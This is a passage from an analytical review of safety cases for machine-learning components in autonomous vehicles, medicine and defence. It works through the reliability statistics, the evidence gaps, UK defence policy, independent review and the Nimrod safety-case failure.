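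The upper bounds may also be too tight. The paper's formula gives each bound as the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of its variance, but the published bounds match the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure in the variance column. Either that column contains standard deviations, or the bounds should be about 0.88%, 1.6% and 0.80%. Even then, the first two would be well below the ordinary test error.

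### Scaling up to camera images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A point in the square has two values, whereas a colour image from the vehicle has 196,608 (256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each). The team therefore used an autoencoder to compress each image into eight values and estimated the operational profile from those. Even eight values, each divided into 250 steps, would give about 15 billion billion cells.

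So the team examined only a sample of cells, each centred on an image reconstructed from the compressed data. They made small random changes to each image's pixels, measured how often the network gave a wrong answer, and averaged the results, giving more weight to images that were more likely under the operational profile.

This average appears to count the operational profile twice. If the collected images already represent normal use, as the method assumes, common situations appear more often in the sample, and the average then gives them more weight as well. A plain average would be correct for such a sample. In the murkier version of the three-cell example, the procedure would give 4.3% instead of the true 7.6%, and the network would wrongly pass the 5% limit. The weights make sense only if the team collected images evenly across situations.

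The team tried the method on two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. For each collection, they trained one model normally and another by adversarial training, which uses images altered to provoke mistakes.

| Model | Ordinary test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
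| Photographs, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the two measures rank the models differently. Adversarial training nearly doubled the ordinary test error but cut the new estimate by more than two-thirds. The new estimate includes the effect of random changes of up to a tenth of each pixel's range. The adversarially trained model is safer if a camera's pictures vary like that, but if they vary mainly because of lighting, viewing angle or drifting silt, the new estimate may favour the wrong model.

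### The underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues present the estimated failure rates for the underwater vehicle only as curves on a graph. They report that adversarial training lowered these rates, but the network's average precision, a standard score for object detection, fell from 0.917 to 0.854 on the test images.

The loss was very uneven across objects. The docking cage's score fell from 0.911 to 0.715, while the oil barrel's barely changed. Docking safely is one of the four mission requirements, so the network with the better overall failure rate could be the worse choice for docking. Separate targets for each kind of object would reveal this, and they could be derived from the fault tree.

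The team also tested a physical ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and the score for one-way signs fell from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy was large enough to harm reliability by their own measure as well.

Another experiment applied the method to CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 simple random samples. This agreement supports the arithmetic, at least for a model with only 11 inputs, but does not test whether the assumed operational profile is right.

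### Assumptions that are hard to meet

Dong and colleagues are unusually open about their assumptions. Each appears in their safety argument as a claim that needs its own justification. They identify these as the main difficulties:

- **Knowing the operational profile.** Developers often collect training data evenly across categories, so the data do not show how often each situation occurs in use. The team suggests reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile during operation.
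- **Labelling each cell.** The safe cell size comes from existing data, and new data may show that it was too large. Empty cells have no independent label.
- **Describing variation within a cell.** The method assumes that all inputs in a cell are equally likely, although real changes in light or water may follow a different pattern.
- **Finding rare errors.** Simple random testing can take too long, so the team used a method that searches for errors in stages.
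- **Sampling enough cells.** With images, testers can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible cells, and the sample may be biased.
- **Combining the uncertainties.** For the simple data, the method treats all the estimates as independent, which the team accepts is hard to justify. For images, it ignores uncertainty in the operational profile and in each cell's error rate.

They doubt that any equally rigorous method can work with weaker assumptions. Their argument also covers only one of the detector's four functions, classifying an object when it first appears. They leave the other three for future work: locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it.

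An enemy would make the first difficulty much worse. In the three-cell example, murky water makes up 5% of inputs because that is how often the vehicle meets it by chance. An enemy who knew about the weakness could hide objects in murky water, and the relevant failure rate would then be closer to 30%.

### What British defence policy requires

Dstl's own guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), includes deliberate attacks among the inputs that developers should expect in operation. It also advises developers to look for evidence against their system. If they find none, they probably have not looked hard enough. The guide warns that a simulator suitable for testing one algorithm may not suit another, and it recommends a separate assurance case for the simulator.

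Binding requirements came later, in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936. Several of its rules bear directly on the underwater vehicle:

| Requirement in JSP 936 | Position in the underwater vehicle study |
|---|---|
| Analyse hazards that the use of AI introduces | Done, with part of the analysis in the paper |
| State the operating context, including the distributions of training and test data | A method for estimating the distribution, but no evidence that the simulated images match real use |
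| Demonstrate safe behaviour on inputs from outside the operational design domain | Not shown |
| Analyse differences between the test environment and the final system | Tests of the physical vehicle left for later |
| Monitor performance in use | Proposed as a way to update the estimates |

The gaps show how much work would remain before a military team could use the argument. They are not breaches, because Dong and colleagues wrote before these rules existed and were demonstrating a method.

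The Ministry of Defence also suggests that developers may need extra examples of rare classes. A team that added them would have to reweight the data before using it to estimate reliability.

Where AI replaces an existing system or a human decision-maker, the policy allows teams to argue that the risk is no greater than before. Dong and colleagues' proposed comparison with divers would fit this rule if the necessary records were available. The policy forbids teams from adopting AI where the difficulties of assurance create too much risk. But it does not specify what failure rate is too high, and Dstl called the question of how much assurance is enough "as yet, an unanswered question".

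The ministry describes much of JSP 936 as an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that it has since appointed senior officers responsible for AI across its organisations. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who list the adequacy of evidence and argument among eight areas of difficulty in putting the rules into practice. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that the duty to monitor AI in use does not yet translate into concrete contract terms.

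### Naval cameras and other military work

The closest public work to a safety case for a real military component is *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, which Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK, presented at a conference in April 2026. Electro-optic systems are cameras and similar sensors for visible and infrared light.

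Murali's approach follows AMLAS and requires stronger assurance as the system becomes more autonomous. It uses SOTIF, the standard SMIRK's developers followed, to find hazards that arise when a ship uses the system in unsuitable conditions, and STPA to find those caused by malfunctions. Monitors check the system's health while it runs. The public summary of the talk has no error rates, test results or safety argument, so outsiders can see which methods Thales chose but not how well the cameras performed.

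Work in the United States has also produced more guidance than evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes a process Pentagon teams could use to prepare, establish and maintain assurance throughout a system's life, but it does not include a completed case. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises both British guidance and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for not specifying how their principles apply to modern, adaptive AI.

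*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see which claims they could support about AI agents that help commanders. It concludes that the practices can support some narrow claims but not broad ones about how a whole system will behave. The review excludes conventional machine learning, so its findings do not apply directly to a camera that recognises ships or mines.

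### What secrecy hides

None of these publications contains a complete safety case for a learned component in military service. Armed forces may have such cases and keep them private. The British rules make this likely, because a model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. Dstl also warns that an attacker may be able to recover training data from a deployed model, which is a technical reason for caution.

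Some of the supporting guidance is also not public. The ministry keeps its collection of good-practice case studies internal. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a military ethics tool developed with Dstl, lists the ministry's ethical risk assessment toolkit as unavailable to the public.

An outsider therefore cannot check the tolerable failure rate or the operational profile, the two figures on which the underwater vehicle's argument depends. Publishing a component's error rate in each condition would not be enough, because the same error rates can pass at one site and fail at another, as the three-cell example shows. To judge the total, a reader would also need to know where the armed forces expect to operate and what they expect to meet there.

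Test failures are just as sensitive. SMIRK's published results show that its anomaly detector often rejected a man in work clothes. An enemy who learned of a similar failure in a naval camera would know how to disguise a boat. Reviewers with security clearance could examine such results, but the public would have to trust that the reviewers were independent and had seen the failures.

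## Claims that stayed hard to support

Military secrecy prevents outsiders from checking a system's tolerable failure rate and its operational profile. Publishing them would not be enough, because both were also hard to justify in the civil cases. Three other claims were hard to support in most of those cases: that test results carry over to real use, that a monitor or a person catches the model's errors, and that the argument stays valid after changes.

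The table below rates seven cases on these five claims. "Supported" means published evidence establishes the claim for the setting the case covers. "Partly supported" means the relevant evidence has an important gap, and "assumed" means the argument depends on the claim but has little or no published evidence for it. The ratings are judgements that take account of later studies of the same system, such as the experiment in which physicians received unsafe advice about sepsis. The table omits the reports on runway alignment and traffic detection because they mainly describe methods.

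| Case | The target is right | The data cover the conditions of use | Results carry over to real use | A monitor or reviewer catches errors | The argument stays valid after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Assumed | Partly supported | Supported, for the simulator only | Partly supported | Partly supported |
| Wildfire detection | Partly supported | Partly supported | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
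| TaxiNet | Partly supported | Assumed | Assumed | Partly supported | Partly supported |
| Runway Sign Classifier | Assumed | Partly supported | Partly supported | Assumed | Assumed |
| AI Clinician | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Partly supported | Assumed |
| Prostate cancer detection | Assumed | Partly supported | Partly supported | Assumed | Partly supported |
| Underwater vehicle | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

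Twenty of the 35 ratings are "assumed" and only one is "supported". SMIRK has the "supported" rating because its safety case covers only the simulator in which the team tested it. The underwater vehicle does worst, partly because Dong and colleagues were demonstrating a method. They left some claims undeveloped because other researchers had already dealt with them, and others because those claims are still hard to argue in general and need expert judgement in each case.

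Paterson and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025 after reviewing how teams had used AMLAS. Their open questions are how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements, and how to check that requirements and test evidence remain valid throughout a system's life.

More testing or data collection would supply some of this evidence, but other evidence cannot be obtained no matter how much work a team does.

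### Choosing the target

The wildfire team had the best basis for its numbers. It took its limits on missed fires and false alerts from FIRMS, the NASA service that responders already use, so a reader can look up the original figures and dispute how the team applied them. The Runway Sign Classifier's developers had the weakest basis, because they chose their numbers arbitrarily. SMIRK's developers borrowed their 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that SMIRK could reach it. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a safety argument can be dangerous if it does not suit the new system, and reusing a number can be dangerous for the same reason.

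Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators use to decide how much risk is acceptable:

- **As low as reasonably practicable.** British law expects developers to keep reducing a risk until further effort and cost would no longer be reasonable.
- **Globally at least equivalent.** French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- **Substantially equivalent.** In the United States, a new medical device must be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
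- **Minimum endogenous mortality.** A new system should not significantly increase the risk to the group of people with the lowest natural death rate.

The wildfire team's approach resembles the French railway rule, which works only if the existing system is acceptable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often compare AI with people or automated systems that nobody formally certified. The wildfire and sepsis cases both have this problem. NASA advises against using FIRMS for tactical decisions, and specialists do not agree that the doses in past sepsis records were right.

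Collecting the safety records for divers and remote operators that Dong and colleagues want could fill part of this gap. The records would show how much risk people run today, but not whether that risk is acceptable or whether people would accept the same risk from a machine. No test can settle those questions, so someone with the authority has to decide them, and a safety case can record who decided and why.

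A team can avoid choosing a numerical safety target by writing an absolute requirement. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) studies an automated valet parking system with the requirement that the car "shall not collide with pedestrians, unless its velocity is zero". The requirement is clear, but no finite number of tests can show that the collision rate is zero.

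### What tests without failures can show

Suppose a component fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in real use. If testers draw n inputs independently from real use, the chance that the component passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
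|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | Just under 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

If a component passes all n tests and n is large, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/n. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

A component can also be good enough and still fail this demonstration. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing 30,000 tests in a row. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate would need to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

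SMIRK braked in all 25 of its main pedestrian scenarios, which would put an upper bound of about 11% on its failure rate if the scenarios had been drawn at random from real driving. The team instead chose them to cover combinations of conditions, so even that modest claim is not justified. In Borg and colleagues' published results, the car started at less than 36 km/h in 14 of the 25, although SMIRK's operational design domain allows speeds up to 70 km/h. The team also repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%, but each repeat closely resembles the original, so the repeats do not double the sample.

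Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for faults, from assessment testing, which estimates how often failures will happen. A good debug test concentrates on scenarios chosen to be difficult or unusual, so its results do not measure how often the system will fail in normal use.

The error can be large. Suppose a detector never fails by day but misses half the pedestrians at night, and a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians are at night. Its true miss rate is 5%. If testers run 30,000 scenarios, all by day, the detector will pass every one, and the formula will give an upper bound on the miss rate of less than one in 10,000.

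Consecutive video frames break the assumption of independence, because a detector that recognises a person in one frame will probably recognise the same person a tenth of a second later. SMIRK's verification data contain 202,712 images of pedestrians, but these come from 1,848 simulated scenarios and show only three human figures. The bound depends on which of these counts as a test. If SMIRK had never missed a pedestrian, the results would be:

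| What counts as one test | Number of tests | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| An image | 202,712 | About one in 68,000 |
| A scenario | 1,848 | About one in 600 |
| A human figure | 3 | 63% |

Whether to count each image as a separate test depends on what causes the misses. Counting images is reasonable if the cause is random noise in each image. If the cause is the person's clothing, SMIRK has had only three tests, and its anomaly detector often rejected the construction worker, which suggests that clothing matters. Borg and colleagues accounted for the dependence between images during training by keeping frames from the same video together when they divided the development data, so that nearly identical images would not appear in both parts.

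Engineers can sometimes manage with fewer tests by using Bayesian methods to combine the results with earlier evidence about the software. Dong and colleagues doubt that this will help much with learned components, because developers will find it hard to gather the earlier evidence.

### Covering the conditions of use

SMIRK's developers came closest to a complete description of their system's environment. They decided which pedestrians to include by going through the simulator's catalogue of objects, which lists everyone who could appear, rather than by studying real traffic. Even so, the training data had no children.

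The underwater vehicle's safety case has the weakest support for the claim that the data represent operating conditions. Its reliability calculation assumes that the collected images reflect how often the vehicle will meet each situation, but the training images came from a simulated pool. Asaadi and colleagues could not check whether the data for TaxiNet's monitor filled any gaps in the data used to train TaxiNet's neural networks, because they had no access to those training images.

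Developers could do much more to learn how often known conditions occur. Dong and colleagues consider the task manageable because the data need no manual labels. For example, a camera on an inspection vehicle could record how murky the water is on each dive without anyone marking the objects in the pictures. Self-driving car companies have an advantage because they have already recorded millions of miles on public roads.

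Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance show how to specify conditions precisely enough for a computer to check. They define rain in centimetres per hour, fog by visibility in metres and light in lux, so the parking system can compare its surroundings with its limits as it drives. They also used simulated runs to refine some of the limits.

When the sun is low, one of the refined rules oddly puts the car outside its permitted conditions if the car's lights are brighter than about 60 lux, but inside them if the lights are dimmer. The reason might be glare, or it might be an accident of the simulated runs. Somebody would have to find out which before relying on the rule in a safety case.

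Measurement cannot prove that a list of real-world conditions is complete, but developers can estimate how often a new one will appear. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a company logged 10,000 trips and 30 unusual conditions appeared exactly once, the chance of meeting a new condition on the next trip would be about 0.3%. The estimate is valid only if future trips resemble the logged ones, and it does not measure how dangerous a new condition would be.

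In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) wrote a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that takes instructions in ordinary language. The case depends on their analysis of how dangerous instructions could affect nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They chose these situations because vehicles normally encounter them. The list is a reasonable start, but it may leave out the rare situations in which an instruction does the most harm.

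### From tests to real use

The prostate cancer software has the best evidence on this point because researchers tested the finished product on patients' samples in three English hospitals. The evidence is still incomplete because the study had no independent diagnosis.

The AI Clinician has the weakest evidence. Its developers had to use old hospital records to estimate what would have happened to patients under different treatment. A randomised trial could provide the missing evidence on whether giving doctors its advice improves average survival. Even a trial could not show that an individual recommendation was the best one, because nobody can treat the same patient again from the same starting point with a different dose.

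The wildfire team's problem is simpler to solve. The team trained and tested the detector on pictures from another satellite, so a single flight with the planned camera could provide the pictures the team needs. Once people had labeled the fires, preferably using ground reports from the same hour, the team could repeat its tests. This would be expensive, but there is no obstacle in principle.

Dong and colleagues say that developers who use simulation as safety evidence must justify its realism, cover enough scenarios, and validate it with some real-world tests. They had not yet tested their own vehicle in a physical tank. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to apply to a real car but say that the data and deployment stages would change the most. Those two stages contain much of the evidence, so a team could reuse much of the argument's structure but might still have to repeat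 most of the tests.

SimLingo's safety case is also limited to a simulator, CARLA. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the accompanying context restricts this to driving in CARLA and states that other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Real pedestrians react to an approaching car and may step back, hurry or wait for it to stop. Random movement can reveal some failures that scripted movement would miss, but it does not show how the system would perform among people who respond to it.

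### Catching the model's errors

TaxiNet's monitor has the most direct evidence, because Asaadi and colleagues compared its warnings with the aircraft's true position and found that it caught many errors that TaxiNet missed. They have not yet shown that the monitor's software is reliable.

SMIRK's anomaly detector cannot catch a missed pedestrian, because it checks only what the pedestrian detector has found. The only automatic protection against a miss in the safety case is the next camera image.

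The claim that human reviewers will catch the software's mistakes has the least support, relative to how much depends on it, in the prostate cancer case. Pathologists are a safeguard against seven of the eight hazards, but nobody has measured how often they accept the software's mistakes.

Researchers could measure how often reviewers miss the software's errors. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of them, they would need to observe 59 errors and see the reviewers catch every one. If the software makes an error in one case out of 100, that would take about 5,900 cases, each with an independent diagnosis.

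Researchers could save time by adding errors deliberately, as they did in the AI Clinician experiment, but frequent errors may keep reviewers unusually alert. Testing at a realistic error rate avoids this problem but requires a large study. The best approach may be to run a small study with added errors to find out which ones reviewers can recognise, and a longer study at a realistic error rate to find out whether they keep looking.

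Automatic monitors avoid the problem of human fatigue, but they may share the model's blind spots. Testers can measure a monitor's performance only in conditions they know about, although the main reason for having a monitor is often to handle conditions nobody has thought of. Developers can reduce the risk of shared blind spots by giving the monitor a different kind of sensor, such as satellite navigation on an aircraft. The monitor still needs its own target, data and tests, so adding one gives the team more claims to support.

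### Keeping the argument valid after changes

Changes outside the model can also undermine a safety case. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component against its safety requirements during use, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes in the environment or organisation that make the requirements unsuitable. For instance, a hospital that switches to concurrent reading could meet every original accuracy requirement and still need a new safety argument, because pathologists now see the software's answer sooner.

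TaxiNet's dynamic assurance case is the most developed answer. Denney and Pai also outline a formal definition of when operational measurements are consistent with the safety case, as a basis for adding consistency checks to their software tool, AdvoCATE. These checks would help engineers notice when an argument no longer matches the system, but would not produce the new test results they need to repair it.

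The wildfire detector is at the other extreme, because the first change, switching to the real camera, would cast doubt on most of the evidence.

After a network is retrained, successful tests of the old version generally can't be counted as tests of the new one. In conventional software, engineers can often show that a change affects only one part of the program and repeat only the related tests. Retraining can alter any of a network's weights, so an improvement in one condition can make the network worse in another. This happened to TaxiNet when researchers added more images of a runway intersection.

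SMIRK's developers made it easier to start again by automating much of the work. Their scripts can reproduce all the simulated data, and automatic checks compare new images with the old ones, for example by looking for unusual colours. A team that changes the model can rerun the tests with fairly little effort. But if the team keeps adjusting the model until it passes the same tests, they stop being independent evidence, and the team will need new ones. Producing those may take a few days in a simulator but could take years in a hospital.

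Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications use models owned by outside companies, which may update them without notice. The application's owner then cannot keep using the assured version. This problem is more contractual than scientific, because a supplier could agree to keep an old version available and to announce changes in advance.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance warn that a fixed safety argument can quickly become obsolete, and Yu and colleagues say that safety cases for autonomous systems are expensive to create and difficult to maintain. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance instead calculate confidence continuously from conditions such as light and weather. Their calculation can account for fog, but it depends on a model of how fog affects the detector. Yu and colleagues provide reusable argument patterns, which save time in writing the argument, but somebody still has to find suitable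 evidence for every lowest-level claim.

### What the cases supported well

The teams were much better at showing how their documents fit together. SMIRK has a table that links 10 of its 12 ML safety requirements to the data requirements that help meet them, and marks the other two as unrelated to the data. Readers can also follow individual changes to the project on GitHub. The hospital team traced each hazard back to a step in the clinical workflow, and the Runway Sign Classifier's developers eventually linked their data requirements to individual images.

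This traceability helps reviewers find gaps, though it does not fill them. SMIRK's table, for example, has no column for the requirement that the data include negative examples, such as pictures of cylinders. Borg and colleagues say they included that requirement mainly to be consistent with earlier work and to anticipate assessors' questions, but negative examples became one of the project's main difficulties.

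Many authors also disclosed errors and weaknesses. SMIRK's log of known weaknesses includes difficulty detecting people who are only partly in view. The wildfire team reported that its detector failed on every urban image, and Dong and colleagues discussed the weaknesses of each of their main assumptions. A later team can respond to a known error by restricting the system's use, adding a test or deciding not to use the system. These records are incomplete, since SMIRK's log leaves out the construction worker, but they make it easier for others to notice what is missing.

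Most of the cases have good evidence for narrow claims about what a particular model did on a particular set of inputs. Lee and colleagues sort safety evidence into seven overlapping categories: tests, explanations of how a model works internally, comparisons, expert judgement, formal methods, operational data and evidence from models of the system. All seven cases in the table include tests, and several add comparisons or expert judgement. Only the prostate cancer case has substantial operational data.

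Earlier research also focused mostly on the model and how to test it. Borg and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Tambon and colleagues, which sorted 217 studies on certifying safety-critical machine learning into robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification and safe reinforcement learning. Researchers also have to study the places where people use a system to find out whether a target is acceptable, which conditions the system will meet, or whether people notice its mistakes.

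## Who checked the arguments

Many of the gaps described so far came to light only because the authors had published enough detail for a reader to redo their calculations. In every case, the people who wrote the safety argument had also built the system, developed the method or worked with the system's maker.

| Case | Who wrote the argument | Who else tested or criticised the system |
|---|---|---|
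| SMIRK | The organisations that built it | Engineers from Infotiv, one of those organisations, who had no part in developing the model |
| Wildfire detection | Craft Prospect and York, including authors of AMLAS | A team from another organisation, which chose the verification images |
| TaxiNet | NASA researchers, with thresholds from industrial partners | Berkeley researchers and Boeing engineers |
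| Runway Sign Classifier | Its developers | Colleagues, who reviewed the requirements and tests |
| AI Clinician | Imperial and York, including three of its creators | Jeter's team, using a different model |
| Prostate cancer detection | York, Oxford and the maker, Paige | Three NHS trusts, in a trial run by the same project |

None of the groups in the last column assessed a whole safety argument. The developers of AMLAS were well placed to apply it to wildfires, but they also had an interest in showing that it works. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its developers, although they invited the developers to give a workshop.

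### The checks on SMIRK

SMIRK's developers held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the plan for the data. The reviewers came from the organisations that wrote the paper. Each reviewed the document alone for two weeks from an assigned point of view, and then they met to compare findings. After the lead authors revised the document, the reviewers checked that the corrections dealt with the problems they had raised.

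The team also used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems they had missed, a technique called capture-recapture. For example, if one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. The reviewers have found 25 different problems, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently. Colleagues on the same project tend to overlook the same problems, which makes the estimate too low.

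The final judgement on the system tests was less independent than Infotiv's tests of the model. The paper's first three authors met online and concluded that SMIRK had passed two key tests, recognising pedestrians and rejecting plain shapes. They came from RISE and Semcon, the organisations that had developed the model. The simulator recorded whether the car braked, so there was little room for bias on that point. But an outside assessor might have asked why the car barely slowed before it hit the running woman.

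Borg and colleagues accept that leaving out most of the details of each partner's contribution threatens the validity of their work.

SMIRK's developers describe its safety case as peer-reviewed because it was part of the paper they submitted for publication. Journal reviewers usually judge whether a method is sound, new and clearly explained. They rarely rerun the tests or inspect the images, and they do not decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have no duty to review the safety case again when the system changes. The revised paper still contained SMIRK's two conflicting limits on repeated misses.

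### Arguing towards a conclusion

A reviewer of a safety case starts with a document meant to show that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson of MIT is the best-known critic of this approach. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises her main objection, that such an argument encourages confirmation bias. People who begin with the conclusion look for evidence that supports it and tend to ignore evidence against it. She also objects that teams often write the safety case after finishing the design, when it can no longer influence the system, or treat it as paperwork.

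Hawkins, who is also the lead author of the AMLAS guidance, takes these criticisms seriously. In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected the claim that teams only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, but called the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic and cites research suggesting that avoiding the bias may be impossible.

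Some choices in the machine learning cases favour the teams' own conclusions. The wildfire team compared the false alerts from a single satellite pass with a monthly limit, and the prostate cancer researchers described changed diagnoses as improvements without an independent diagnosis to compare them with. These examples are consistent with confirmation bias but don't prove it. But the SMIRK team made a mistake that understated their system's performance, and several teams disclosed their own failures.

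### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and touched a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which a training company reproduces as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

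Three organisations had a chance to notice the danger:

- BAE Systems, which wrote most of the safety case, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard was among them. The company gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.
- The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard as tolerable.
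- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ was independent of the company that wrote the safety case, but this made no difference because QinetiQ's staff did not examine the argument.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. These include arguing that the equipment is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and auditing the process instead of the substance. He also warns that GSN diagrams can become so large that their complexity gives false comfort.

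Haddon-Cave thought the military safety case system had become dangerous, but he calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Critics sometimes cite the disaster as evidence against safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, for example, says that the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Very few of the staff at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed. Haddon-Cave proposed involving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming safety cases "risk cases".

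He also wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write these documents instead of outsourcing them. This is compatible with independent review, because the writers need to know the system well and the reviewers need to be free to object. The prostate cancer case does well on the first requirement, since its authors included people from Oxford's hospitals as well as the software's maker.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

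To counter confirmation bias, Hawkins requires developers to challenge the argument as they write it. After adding each level of claims, they look for defeaters, which he calls challenges. A challenge can be evidence that a claim is false, or it can show that the evidence offered does not support the claim, which may still be true.

The developers can respond by showing that a challenge is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, or giving reasons for confidence in a doubtful item. If the challenge concerns future use, they can monitor for the problem or add an argument about how people will operate the system. An independent review follows once they have a version ready, and they keep a record of the challenges for later readers.

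Hawkins illustrates the method with a simplified insulin pump. The developers list low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as hazards. While looking for challenges, they note that materials in earlier pumps could cause allergic reactions, so they add that hazard and a claim about it. Since the list could still be incomplete, they also explain how they compiled it and give users a way to report new hazards.

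This approach lets the developers act on doubts while the design is still easy to change. Its weakness is that they are challenging their own work and may not think of the most important challenge.

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. The card records basic details such as a version number and status, along with what the defeater affects, why it matters, who found it, when and where it arises, and how the team will deal with it. They found several published defeaters too vague to be useful, amounting to little more than "unless it doesn't work".

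One of their examples is a drone that combines radar, a camera and radio signals to avoid other aircraft. If the sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. According to the card, this problem occurred in 15% of 100 test missions, and the proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. Because the causes and the remedy are on the same card, a reviewer can see that the remedy doesn't address radar clutter, one of the listed causes.

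A card for SMIRK could cover the construction worker whom its anomaly detector often rejected:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Open |
| What | The claim is that SMIRK identifies pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. The defeater is that it may reject people in work clothes. |
| Why | The anomaly detector added 2,546 misses for the worker, all within 50 metres. That is about 8% of his images at that range, against a limit of 7%. |
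| Who | A reader of the published results, who had to estimate the number of close-range images of the worker |
| When | In tests on the verification data |
| Where | In the anomaly detector, which is active only beyond 10 metres |
| How | Count the worker's misses at each distance, add work clothes to the training images, and test the new model on figures it has not seen. Other unusual clothing would remain a risk. |

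The estimate in the "why" row is fairly secure, because the children's scenarios match the worker's, and Borg and colleagues report that the children's scenarios yielded 30,731 images within 50 metres. Checking it would need no new simulation, because the model and images are already available.

Cards do not ensure that a team is honest. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records minor doubts and leaves out serious ones to make the argument look robust. They suggest third-party assessment as one remedy.

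### Putting a number on confidence

Another response to the critics is to state how much confidence each claim deserves. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, their usual formulas are:

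belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 before any observations and shrinks as evidence accumulates, whether the evidence is favorable or unfavorable. In the paper's example, a traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The paper then adds some uncertainty to reflect doubts about the quality of the data.

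The belief figure is almost the same as the share of cones the detector found, but it is easy to misread as the probability that the detector is good enough. If safety required the detector to find 99% of cones, these results would be strong evidence that it had failed, yet the belief would still be 0.96.

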